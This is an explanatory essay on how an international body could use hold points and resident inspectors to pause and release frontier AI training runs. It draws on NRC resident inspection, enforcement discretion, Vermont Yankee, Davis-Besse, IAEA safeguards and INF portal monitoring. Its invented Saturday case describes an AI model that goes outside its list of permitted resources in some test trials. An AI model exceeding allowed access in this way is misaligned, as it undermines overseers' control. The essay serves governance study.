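# Resident inspectors and the authority to release hold points in frontier AI training

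## What is a hold point, and what would a resident inspector do at one?

A hold point is a predetermined stage at which work must stop until a named authority releases it. The term comes from quality assurance, the discipline of checking work as it is done, and nuclear construction uses hold points heavily. Builders place them just before steps that make earlier work hard to inspect or undo, such as the first pour of concrete over reinforcing steel.

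An international body could apply hold points to the training of the most capable AI models. Training would stop at agreed stages, and someone acting for the body would decide whether it could continue. That person could be a resident inspector, an official of an outside authority who normally works at the inspected site. No international body has such powers over AI today, so everything below about inspectors in AI companies describes a possible design.

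### Why a training run can stop and start again

A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model produces outputs for a batch of examples, and software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. These steps repeat an enormous number of times. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. That stage counts as part of the run here because a model can learn dangerous skills then too.

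A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers save checkpoints routinely, for a mundane reason: in a cluster of many thousands of chips something is always breaking, and without a recent copy each failure would throw away the work done so far. To resume properly they also save some bookkeeping, mainly the running averages that set the size of each adjustment and the run's place in the training data. The next step then depends only on this saved state and the next batch of data. Elapsed time does not enter into it. A run that stops at two in the morning can continue that afternoon, or a month later, along very nearly the same path. (Tiny rounding differences creep in, and reinforcement learning may lose some half-finished attempts at tasks, which the software simply starts again.)

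Hold points suit AI training better than construction in that a checkpoint doesn't change during a pause, whereas half-poured concrete hardens. Waiting still leaves chips idle and delays the finish, which can cost a lot of money.

Unlike a half-built reactor, a checkpoint from an unfinished training run is a working model. While training was on hold, the developer's staff could still use the checkpoint to write code or run experiments, or someone could copy it and continue training in another data centre. An order that stopped only the training would not prevent this, so a hold would also need terms for using and copying the checkpoint.

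### Hold points and witness points

The best-known legal wording on hold points comes from Appendix B of Part 50 in Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which sets quality-assurance duties for companies that build and run nuclear plants. Its Criterion X, on inspection, describes mandatory hold points as stages that the applicant's designated representative must witness or inspect, and "beyond which work shall not proceed without the consent" of that representative. The sentence does not mention the regulator, and because the applicant is the company seeking or holding the licence, the person who lets work continue answers to the company.

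Other parts of the appendix require some independence within the company. Criterion X bars people from inspecting their own work and requires the company to mark hold points in its documents. Criterion I, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reprints in full, requires quality-assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review whether a builder's procedures for concrete work adequately control the hold points, but they don't give the consent to proceed themselves.

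Elsewhere, regulators can impose hold points themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises in its guide on nuclear construction that a regulator may do so, for instance, when excavation reaches rock, at first concrete, or when fuel arrives on site. The licensee may set others. The agency recommends announcing hold points as early as possible so that the builder can plan around them. It also recommends choosing them to allow observation or testing before an irreversible step and to check that the builder is ready for the next stage. If the regulator finds defects, it may demand a plan to correct them before work moves on. In Britain, *Civil engineering (Annex 4)*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, treats regulatory hold points as an expected part of any major nuclear project.

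A witness point is weaker than a hold point, where work must wait for the inspector. Criterion X doesn't define witness points, but ordinary building practice does. Under Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a page from an Australian builder's quality manual, the assigned party may inspect at a witness point, but later work may proceed even if they don't.

Suppose a crew is placing reinforcing steel in layers for a deep foundation. If the second layer is a witness point, the crew invites the inspector, waits until the agreed time and then carries on, even if the inspector hasn't come. If it is a hold point, nobody places the third layer until the named person has looked at the second and agreed. ONR warns that without checks alongside this kind of work, errors may be found only after further layers are in place, when they are difficult or impossible to fix. A witness point is enough where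 a missed check can be made up later, which might not be possible here.

Training is easier to reverse than pouring concrete, since a developer can delete a checkpoint and go back to an earlier one. But nobody can undo what the more capable model does in the meantime, or the theft of its weights. This is a reason to place hold points before expected jumps in capability, and to run the tests before the model gets wider access to the company's systems. The IAEA's preference for work that people can observe and test applies more easily to AI, because a checkpoint doesn't change while they examine it.

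### Observing, stopping, extending and releasing

An inspector's "authority" over a site can mean at least four different powers, and an inspector could hold any of them without the rest.

An inspector with the power to observe can enter the site, watch, read records and ask questions. Observing changes nothing on site directly, but the other three powers depend on it. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have extensive power to observe. According to the NRC glossary entry *Resident Inspector*, last updated in 2018, each inspects a plant full-time, and every site has at least two, with an office there. The next section covers what they may decide.

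An inspector stops work at an unplanned moment, because of something they have seen. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019), in its criteria for reviewing structural concrete at nuclear facilities, treats this separately from hold points. Construction procedures must reference the required hold points and must also address the quality-assurance department's authority to stop work. A site needs both because problems can arise between scheduled checks.

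Extending a hold keeps the run paused beyond the planned time. Because the run has already stopped, the inspector does not have to show that anything is wrong, only that the evidence is not yet good enough. Releasing a hold lets the run continue. Whoever releases it vouches, on the body's behalf, that the conditions for continuing have been met.

The power to extend a hold and the power to release it carry different risks, even if the same person has both. A mistaken extension wastes time and money until the hold is released. After a mistaken release, an inspector with the power to stop work can halt the run again but cannot undo what happened in between. The two powers also attract different pressure. A developer with idle chips has a strong reason to press whoever can release the hold, and much less reason to press someone who can only extend it. Whether an inspector should have both powers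 is the central design question, but it does not have to be settled to see what each would mean on a night when something goes wrong.

### An invented case: Saturday, 02:00

The following case, including its numbers, is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer is training a frontier model on 100,000 chips. At 02:00 on a Saturday, the run reaches a hold point. The software saves a checkpoint and training stops. The rules require a decision within 12 hours, by 14:00. One resident inspector is on duty.

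The developer runs an agreed set of tests, and by 04:00 the results are in. All but one are clearly satisfactory. The remaining test measures how often the model, given a task and a list of things it may touch, goes outside the list. The agreed limit is 1 percent of trials. In 200 trials, the evaluators have flagged three cases, or 1.5 percent. Two are clear violations. In the third, the model opened a file that the instructions neither allowed nor forbade. Without that case, the rate is exactly 1 percent, which passes.

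Rereading the third case would not settle much anyway, because 200 trials are too few. With three failures in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Running 2,000 trials would cut that range to less than a third of its width if the rate stayed the same, but it would take 20 hours on the machines set aside for testing, and only ten hours remain. The held run's idle chips could do the job faster, but it is four in the morning, and moving a test to different machines takes engineers.

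Waiting also costs $200,000 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour for the idle cluster, so the planned 12 hours come to $2.4 million. Extending the wait from 14:00 on Saturday to 09:00 on Monday would add 43 hours and $8.6 million.

Depending on the powers the body has delegated, the inspector could do any of the following.

| The inspector's choice | What happens to the run | Whom it affects most |
|---|---|---|
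| Send the evidence to headquarters and leave the decision there | It stays on hold while others decide | Analysts and board members, who must judge a case they have not seen at first hand, on a weekend |
| Ask for the larger test on the idle chips | It stays on hold, perhaps with an answer by 14:00 | The developer's engineers, called in at night |
| Extend the hold until Monday | It stays on hold past the deadline | The developer, which pays for idle chips; its government, if it fears that rivals abroad are catching up |
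| Release the run | It resumes | The public and other states, which bear the risk if the third case was a real warning; the inspector, who must answer for the decision |
| Release it only as far as a new, nearer hold point | It resumes for a limited stretch | The same people, with less at stake; the developer, which must stop again sooner |
| Order staff to stop using the checkpoint | No change, since training has already stopped | Teams inside the company that had planned to put the new model to work |

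The inspector could also do nothing, and then the outcome at 14:00 would depend on the default rule, which sets what happens when a deadline passes without a decision.

None of these choices is obviously right. A cautious inspector would probably ask for the larger test first, which uses up hours but doesn't commit anyone to a decision. But the test may not finish, or it may come back at 1.1 percent. ONR expects construction sites to define the prerequisites for release and the records behind the decision before they reach a hold point. The AI case shows both the value and the limit of that advice, because the developer and the body had agreed on a number in advance but not on what to do if the measurement was too coarse to show which side of it the model was on.

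### What exists today

No international body has the authority to halt a training run or to release it to continue. The nearest proposals concern approval and verification more broadly. In one design from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that its plan is safe enough, and an international body would approve or reject it. The plan would cover the training data, the tests to run during training and the later uses of the model. Checkers could then repeat parts of the computation to confirm that the developer had trained as declared, and international inspectors might review the code if that was not enough. The international body would be approving a plan, and a hold point would add a second review once there was a partly trained model to test.

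Both would depend on knowing that the held run had not continued somewhere else, which is still difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development through six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. However, the technical research needs significant progress first.

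Governments have so far intervened mainly at stages other than training. In the United States, Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune*, the Trump administration restricted access to frontier models in the two months to late July 2026. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. Those measures governed who could use a model after it was trained. The staff statement that Nolan was reporting on asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, which it said the world lacks. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

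The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the training stage. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's consent to train. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require security assessments for certain services offered to the public and exempt development work that does not reach the public. A developer under either set of rules could therefore continue training past 02:00 on that Saturday without asking anyone outside the company for permission.

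## What can a US nuclear resident inspector decide?

American resident inspectors can see nearly everything at a nuclear plant, but they have no formal power to shut it down or approve its restart. Senior NRC officials in regional offices and at headquarters make these decisions. Residents influence these decisions by reporting what they find, and sometimes by persuading the plant's operators that a piece of equipment doesn't work.

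### How the programme grew

Before 1974, inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. They spent most of the rest preparing inspections and evaluating the results. NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that inspectors had little time to check the work itself, so they had to place a lot of trust in the company's records.

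In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial with two inspectors, each living near two sites. NRC commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and the first 20 sites got residents the following year. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident strengthened the case for residents, but that September the NRC had only 40 on site against a goal of 49, partly because it had moved staff to the accident response. It planned for 157 by the end of fiscal year 1980. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) recounts that every operating plant site had residents by 1981.

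In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, close to the number it had planned four decades earlier. The agency had wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check the companies' work independently and respond better to incidents, none of which requires an inspector to rule on anything.

### A resident's ordinary work

On a typical day a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' log, walks through parts of the plant and watches tests or repairs. Residents also check whether the company has fixed the problems it recorded, and they ask employees about safety concerns. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, they also receive allegations and respond to events, and the results go into public quarterly reports. Visiting teams have long done the more specialised inspections. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating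 Nuclear Plants* (1985) describes regional inspectors doing this work while residents watched daily operations.

Federal rules (10 CFR 50.70) require a company to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the site's entry requirements. The company's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An AI inspection body would probably want both rules, since a developer could otherwise hide problems with a test before the inspector arrived.

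When residents find a significant safety problem, they tell the plant's operators and their own managers, and the NRC considers whether to take enforcement action. The system therefore depends on residents being able to reach someone who understands the problem. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports a survey of residents by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Only 52 percent felt they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and only 53 percent could easily identify whom to ask for technical help at headquarters.

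### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is reducing inspection. In 2025 it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, rather than aim for a number between the minimum and the maximum as before. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners voted for a larger revision. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this revision, the 2025 changes and others then proposed for security inspections together cut the hours of baseline inspection, which every plant routinely receives, by 38 percent. Agency staff called this the most substantial change since the present oversight process began in 2000. A vote on April 3 cut the resources for security inspections by about half.

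Each operating plant keeps its two residents, but their work will change. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the commissioners eliminated five of the residents' inspection procedures and kept eight. The parts of the eliminated procedures that matter most for risk will move into other procedures. Residents will take on some work that visiting regional teams used to do, and inspectors will do more of their work remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

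The agency attributes the cuts to better industry performance, new technology and two political instructions: the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law, and Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 order to reform the NRC. Companies have had fewer problems in some of these areas, and it is reasonable to consider cutting an inspection that never finds anything. But some staff objected. One told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety findings. The inspections may be partly responsible for the long record of good results, so that record is an uncertain guide to how plants will behave with fewer inspections.

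The order also led the NRC to reorganise. According to Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, the agency is creating new offices, including an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. Some of the job titles below come from documents from 2006 and 2023 and may change as a result. The inspection cuts affect how much residents inspect, but not who may stop a plant.

### Who can shut a plant

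A resident inspector cannot shut down a reactor on their own authority. To force a shutdown, senior NRC officials sign an order on the Commission's behalf that suspends or modifies the company's licence. They can make the order take effect immediately if public safety requires it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

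Orders like that are rare, and most required shutdowns need no decision by the NRC. Every plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and how long the plant may run without it. If a safety pump breaks and the company can't repair it within the allowed time, its operators must usually shut the reactor down.

A resident inspector can have a lot of influence without the power to give orders. Suppose a pump is vibrating badly, but the operators believe it would still work in an emergency. If the resident persuades them that it would not, the licence's time limit for restoring the pump starts to run. If they still disagree, the resident can call a manager in the regional office, who can press the company or bring in specialists.

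Resident inspectors for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees certain government nuclear weapons sites, have an even more limited role. They gather information for the Board and give site staff informal feedback, according to DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors*.

### Running past a licence limit

Companies sometimes ask the NRC to let a plant keep running when its licence would otherwise require a shutdown. The agency may grant a notice of enforcement discretion, a promise not to enforce a particular licence requirement for a short, stated time. This procedure, set out in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), is probably the closest American match to the Saturday-morning case, because officials must judge incomplete evidence before a deadline.

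Such a waiver can improve safety because changing a reactor's state carries risks. The NRC regards a plant as safest when it is shut down or running at power, and a sudden move between the two can strain equipment. If a repair needs only a few more hours, forcing a shutdown and restart might create more danger than it prevents. An AI developer would have a much weaker argument for a waiver, because a saved checkpoint does not become more dangerous during a pause.

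Suppose an emergency generator breaks at noon on Tuesday, and the licence allows 72 hours to repair it. By Friday morning the company knows it will need until midnight, 12 hours past the limit. The resident should already have warned a branch chief in the regional office and the plant's project manager at headquarters that a request might be coming, and explained why.

The company must show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and that there is no time to change the licence in the ordinary way. It must also explain the cause, set out a repair schedule and describe temporary precautions, such as postponing other maintenance. The NRC will not use the procedure for planned maintenance or after the company has broken the licence.

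Then analysts estimate the extra risk. The main measure multiplies the increase in the yearly rate of core damage by the length of the extension:

Extra risk = (rate with the equipment out of service − normal rate) × extra time

Suppose the broken generator raises the rate of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 per year. Twelve hours is 12/8,760 of a year, so the extra risk over that period is 0.00004 × 12/8,760, or about 1 in 18 million. This is below the NRC's guideline of 1 in 2 million. The NRC also has a stricter guideline for a large early release of radiation. Meeting both guidelines is not enough to decide the matter, because the company could still have misunderstood why the generator failed.

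At least nine NRC staff normally take part in the review, including the senior resident, risk analysts, and managers from the region and headquarters. They talk to the company by telephone, on a recorded line where possible, and the agency's operations centre can reach people outside office hours. Where practicable, the resident, the branch chief and the project manager check the company's claims by reading records or inspecting the equipment.

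The regional administrator, who heads the regional office, decides on the request after obtaining headquarters managers' agreement. The administrator may delegate the decision to a deputy, or to a division director or deputy division director in the region, but to no one lower. The branch chief who supervises the resident therefore cannot grant the request.

If the NRC has not decided when the time runs out, the company must comply with its licence, and the staff may not let it ignore the limit while they deliberate. In the example, the operators would have to start shutting the plant down at noon on Friday, even if the officials were still talking. This default takes some pressure off the officials, since a missed call or an unfinished calculation cannot accidentally result in a waiver.

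After the NRC grants a waiver, the senior resident opens a follow-up inspection, and the company must confirm its request in writing within two working days. The regional administrator can end the waiver early for any reason, and the NRC must end it if new information undermines the case for it.

Assigning these decisions to senior officials has not guaranteed consistency. In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff had applied the policy inconsistently, and set up a team to review it. Leaving the decision to one inspector at each site would probably make inconsistency worse, because inspectors working alone have fewer chances to compare cases. Still, the procedure shows that an agency can decide quickly without leaving the decision to staff at the site, provided that the right officials can be reached by phone.

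### Vermont Yankee's timed pauses

A power increase at Vermont Yankee in 2006 more closely resembles a series of AI hold points. The NRC allowed the plant to raise its reactor's heat output by about 20 percent, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The review had taken more than two years and over 11,000 staff-hours, according to the NRC (2006). The remaining worry was that faster steam could shake the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam, until it cracked. That had happened at Quad Cities, another plant that had raised its power.

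The agency therefore required the company, Entergy, to go up in steps. The licence amendment that Ennis (2006), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*, sent to Entergy set hold points at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the original power. At each, Entergy had to:

1. Hold the power steady for 24 hours while collecting data from 32 strain gauges on the steam pipes.
2. Inspect the plant, evaluate the dryer and send the evaluation to the NRC's project manager.
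3. Wait another 96 hours after the project manager confirmed receiving it.

The licence condition let Entergy take the next step without NRC approval if the agency said nothing during the 96 hours. Entergy had separately promised not to raise power if NRC staff identified a safety concern. In effect, the agency had a limited time to object, which is weaker than a true hold point.

Other limits required Entergy to stop the power increase even if no inspector ordered it. If vibration readings reached a lower limit, Entergy had to pause and justify going further. If they reached a higher one, it had to reduce power until the readings came back down.

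Entergy began raising power on March 4, and readings reached the lower limit the next day, at 105 percent power. *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) records that the company finished its evaluation on March 26 and that the NRC told it on March 31 that the staff did not object to continuing. Readings reached the limit again on April 6, at 112.5 percent. Entergy sent its evaluation on April 20, and the NRC raised no objection the next day.

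The two pauses lasted 41 days in total, and Entergy was still preparing its case for 35 of them. During the second pause, the staff studied the data and discussed them with Entergy while it prepared, which helps explain how they could answer in a day. For a developer worried about idle chips, this suggests that agreeing early on how to evaluate a bad result may save more time than having someone on site who can release the hold.

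At both pauses, Entergy also revised the limits. In March it used a better model and more precise measurements to justify higher limits. In April it assumed more uncertainty, which lowered the general limit but allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the pipes were vibrating. NRC engineers at headquarters, with consultants from Argonne National Laboratory, examined whether the new limits still kept the stress on the dryer safe. They also considered newly discovered cracking at Quad Cities.

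Doing this required more than comparing a reading with the agreed limit. The developer in the Saturday case might similarly argue that the third flagged trial should not count or that the 1 percent limit was too strict for this test, and it might be right. But judging that argument takes different knowledge from confirming that the test took place as described, and a resident might be well placed only to confirm the test.

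Silence has opposite effects in the two American procedures:

| | Enforcement discretion | Vermont Yankee hold points |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | To keep running past a licence limit | To raise power to the next level |
| Who decides | The regional administrator or a senior delegate, with headquarters' agreement | Nobody has to approve; NRC staff may raise a concern |
| Time available | Whatever the licence limit leaves | 96 hours after the NRC confirms receipt |
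| If the NRC says nothing | The company must comply, which may mean shutting down | The company may raise power |
| The resident's part | Warns managers, joins the review, checks claims, follows up | The licence condition assigns none |

Letting silence count as permission was less risky at Vermont Yankee because the NRC had already approved the full power increase after a long review, and the automatic limits still applied. A body overseeing a new and more capable AI model would usually know less in advance about what the next stage of training would produce, so it would have less reason to accept that default.

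### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

All of this depends on residents recognising a serious problem, which those at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, failed to do. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers found a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle over several years, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside.

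In a review published in 2004, congressional auditors found that the residents knew about some of the signs, such as boric acid deposits on the vessel lid and air monitors clogged with deposits. The residents did not realise that these could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

Managers at headquarters knew that other plants had found cracked nozzles, and in late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection. The company wanted to wait, and the agency accepted a shutdown in mid-February 2002 instead. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The agency's chairman disputed this.

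The NRC's own task force found that the agency, the company and the industry had failed to follow up properly on experience at other plants. It also criticised the company for giving safety problems too little attention, and the NRC for not putting together the information it already had.

Davis-Besse does not settle who in an AI inspectorate should have the power to stop work. Giving the residents power to stop the plant would probably not have helped, because they did not know they had a reason to use it. Senior officials did have that power, but they drafted a shutdown order and then agreed to wait. The most likely improvement would have been for someone to connect the clogged monitors in Ohio with the cracked nozzles elsewhere, which would have required better-trained staff on site and closer contact with off-site specialists.

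Davis-Besse also shows how the NRC approves a restart after a serious shutdown. A week after the discovery, the agency sent the company a confirmatory action letter, which records steps a company has agreed to take. In this case, the steps included getting the NRC's approval before restarting. Such a letter has less legal force than an order, but the agency can issue an order if the company doesn't take the agreed steps.

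The NRC then oversaw the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for reactors shut down because of significant performance or operational problems. A panel of managers and staff from the region and headquarters lists the problems to resolve, follows the inspections and recommends whether the plant should restart. The senior resident normally sits on the panel and reports on conditions at the site, but the regional administrator approves the restart after consulting headquarters. Davis-Besse received approval in March 2004, two years after workers found the cavity.

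### Which powers an AI body would be copying

Of the four powers set out earlier, US resident inspectors have only the power to observe. They cannot stop, extend or release anything in the NRC's name. They can prompt a stop by showing operators that equipment has failed or by alerting officials who can issue an order, and their evidence may lengthen a shutdown or help to end one.

Under similar rules, the inspector on duty at 02:00 on that Saturday would check that the tests had used the right checkpoint, read the record of the disputed third case and wake the people who had to decide. If they had not answered by 14:00, the inspector could not release the run or extend the hold. Under the rule for enforcement discretion, the run would stay on hold. If the body had copied the condition at Vermont Yankee, training could resume even though no one had judged whether the model passed.

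## What can international inspectors decide on site?

International inspectors mostly decide what to examine and what to put in their reports. The main agreements on nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons don't let an individual inspector shut a plant or approve the next step of its work. An American resident inspector at least belongs to an agency that can suspend a plant's licence, while an international inspector relies on the consent of the host government, which can in practice end the inspections.

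However, some of these agreements require work to wait for a check, and one early set of nuclear rules barred certain shipments until an international agency was satisfied.

### How the IAEA divides the work

IAEA safeguards are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* is the model for its agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. It allows inspectors to examine records, make their own measurements, test instruments, and use cameras and seals. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, measure some of their properties and compare the results with the operator's records.

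For each part of a plant, the agency then calculates a balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 45 kg and measures 104.2 kg at the end. That leaves 0.8 kg unaccounted for. If the total measurement error could be as much as 1 kg, the gap might just be measurement error. If the measurements are accurate to 0.1 kg, the gap needs another explanation. The standard text therefore requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. The inspector in the Saturday case had the same difficulty with three failures in 200 trials.

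Inspectors supply measurements, and the agency draws the conclusions. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes timely access for inspectors as essential support for those conclusions. But headquarters in Vienna also has the state's reports, satellite images and results from other sites. For 2024 the agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an older, simplified arrangement that significantly limited what the agency could conclude. An inspector could therefore finish every assigned check in a country and the agency could still be unable to draw a conclusion about it.

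IAEA inspectors must avoid delaying a plant's operation, and they may not run its equipment or direct its staff. If they need the operator to do something, such as move a container so that they can weigh it, they have to ask. National law can oblige the operator to agree. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, for example, American companies must ship samples for an IAEA inspector who asks and let the IAEA apply its seals. An AI body would need similar laws in each host state, because a treaty that binds the state may not directly bind the developer.

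Only the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, can make a more forceful demand. If the Director General reports a problem and the Board decides that verification urgently requires the state to act, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even if they are still in dispute.

### Seals and shipments

An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container or tampered with equipment, but it doesn't lock anything. The agency may apply seals where the state has agreed to them. The standard text's articles on inspection don't require an operator to wait for an inspector before breaking a seal, though detailed arrangements for a particular plant can provide for an inspector to attend. Operators have good cause to wait anyway, because breaking a seal without warning gives the agency a reason to measure the contents again.

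IAEA inspectors have often had to take a seal back to Vienna to find out whether anyone had tampered with it. The agency has developed a seal that they can check on site by comparing new photographs with reference ones, and it planned to expand the seal's use from 2023. This could save a lot of work, since inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA.

The new seal lets an inspector establish a fact on the spot without having to judge the state's compliance. Similarly, a resident inspector at an AI company could compare hashes to confirm that the evaluators had tested the right checkpoint. A hash is a short code computed from the checkpoint file, and it changes if anyone alters the weights.

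The standard text treats international shipments much like the witness points described earlier. A state must announce larger shipments of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares them for transport. Inspectors can then identify, measure and seal the material. But the agency may not delay the shipment, even if its inspectors haven't finished, or delay the unpacking of material arriving from abroad.

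The IAEA's older safeguards system, adopted in 1965 and extended in 1966 and 1968, was stricter. It barred safeguarded material from leaving a state until the agency had "satisfied itself" that one of four conditions applied (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). For example, the material might be returning to the country that supplied it, or the agency might have arranged to safeguard it at its destination.

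This was a true hold point, and an international body had the authority to release it. But the rule gave the decision to the agency as a whole, and officials could settle most of these conditions from documents. They did not have to predict what the material would do next, whereas a body releasing a training run would have to predict what the model would do.

Under the older system, the agency could not even ask a state to stop building or operating a major nuclear plant without an explicit decision by the Board. An inspector who thought a plant should stop could only report that view.

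The standard text still requires advance agreement in one case. Before a state uses safeguarded material for a non-nuclear purpose, such as making alloys, it must agree with the agency on when safeguards on that material may end. Settling this first makes sense because the material may be hard to recover afterwards.

### Long-term presence at Rokkasho, in Iran and at Zaporizhzhia

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to separate plutonium from about 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA treats about 8 kg as enough to make a nuclear weapon. A 1 percent measurement error over a year would come to 80 kg, ten times that amount, so an annual stocktake would not be enough.

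The agency inspects plants of this kind continuously, with inspectors and instruments following the material while the plant runs. PNNL, a US government laboratory, traces early work on this to Tokai, a smaller Japanese plant that opened in 1978. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan have jointly operated an on-site laboratory since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Inspectors therefore don't have to send every sample to the agency's laboratory in Austria and wait for the results.

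None of this gives the inspectors control over the process, because Japan's safeguards agreement follows the standard text. The Japanese regulator decides whether the plant may operate. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Business Permit of JNFL Rokkasho Reprocessing Facility* (2020) records that the operator applied in January 2014 to change its permit to meet new safety rules. The regulator approved the change in July 2020, and that November the plant was still undergoing inspections before it could enter service. International staff had been on site for years while the regulator carried out this review.

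The IAEA had a broader presence in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran agreed to a long-term IAEA presence, daily access to its enrichment plant at Natanz, and electronic seals and enrichment monitors. Inspectors could quickly detect if Iran exceeded a limit, but they couldn't switch off a centrifuge. In January 2023, for example, inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, another enrichment plant, and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. The agency reported this to its member states.

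That presence shrank in stages. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022, though ordinary safeguards inspections continued. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation and the agency withdrew its inspectors from the country. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August but, as of 3 September, had visited no other safeguarded site since the attacks. The agency warned that the longer it could not check Iran's declared nuclear material, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurance about that material.

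Losing access would do damage faster in AI. If a host state expelled the inspectors during a hold, the developer could resume training within minutes, and the inspection body might not know.

The IAEA's presence at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine has focused more on observing and reporting on the plant's safety than on counting material. The agency established a team there in September 2022, after Russian forces seized the plant that March. Ukraine agreed to the team's presence, and Russia allowed it access.

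In June 2023 Ukraine's nuclear regulator ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, in which the cooling water is below boiling point. To produce steam, the plant's Russian-controlled management kept at least one reactor hotter for much of the time until April 2024. IAEA staff could report this and urge the managers to find another source of steam, but had no power to enforce the Ukrainian order.

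Still, having people on site gave the agency more influence than its formal powers suggest. In October 2025, after the plant had spent four weeks without grid power, the IAEA arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines. A resident inspector at an AI company might also get a problem fixed by persuading both sides, without issuing a decision.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

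The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, including the Soviet SS-20, and put resident inspectors outside missile factories. At the Votkinsk factory, the Soviet Union was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. Its first stage resembled that of the SS-20, and the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that inspectors could tell them apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

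The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limited each resident team to 30 people. On 2 July 1988, the first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. For up to 13 years, each team could watch the plant's gates around the clock and patrol its perimeter, but could not enter the plant.

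At Votkinsk, a check on a departing missile worked like this:

1. Soviet staff told the inspectors, before the shipment reached the gate, whether it contained a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as a banned one.
2. The inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle.
3. If it contained a declared missile, they could measure the canister and take an image of what was inside.
4. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

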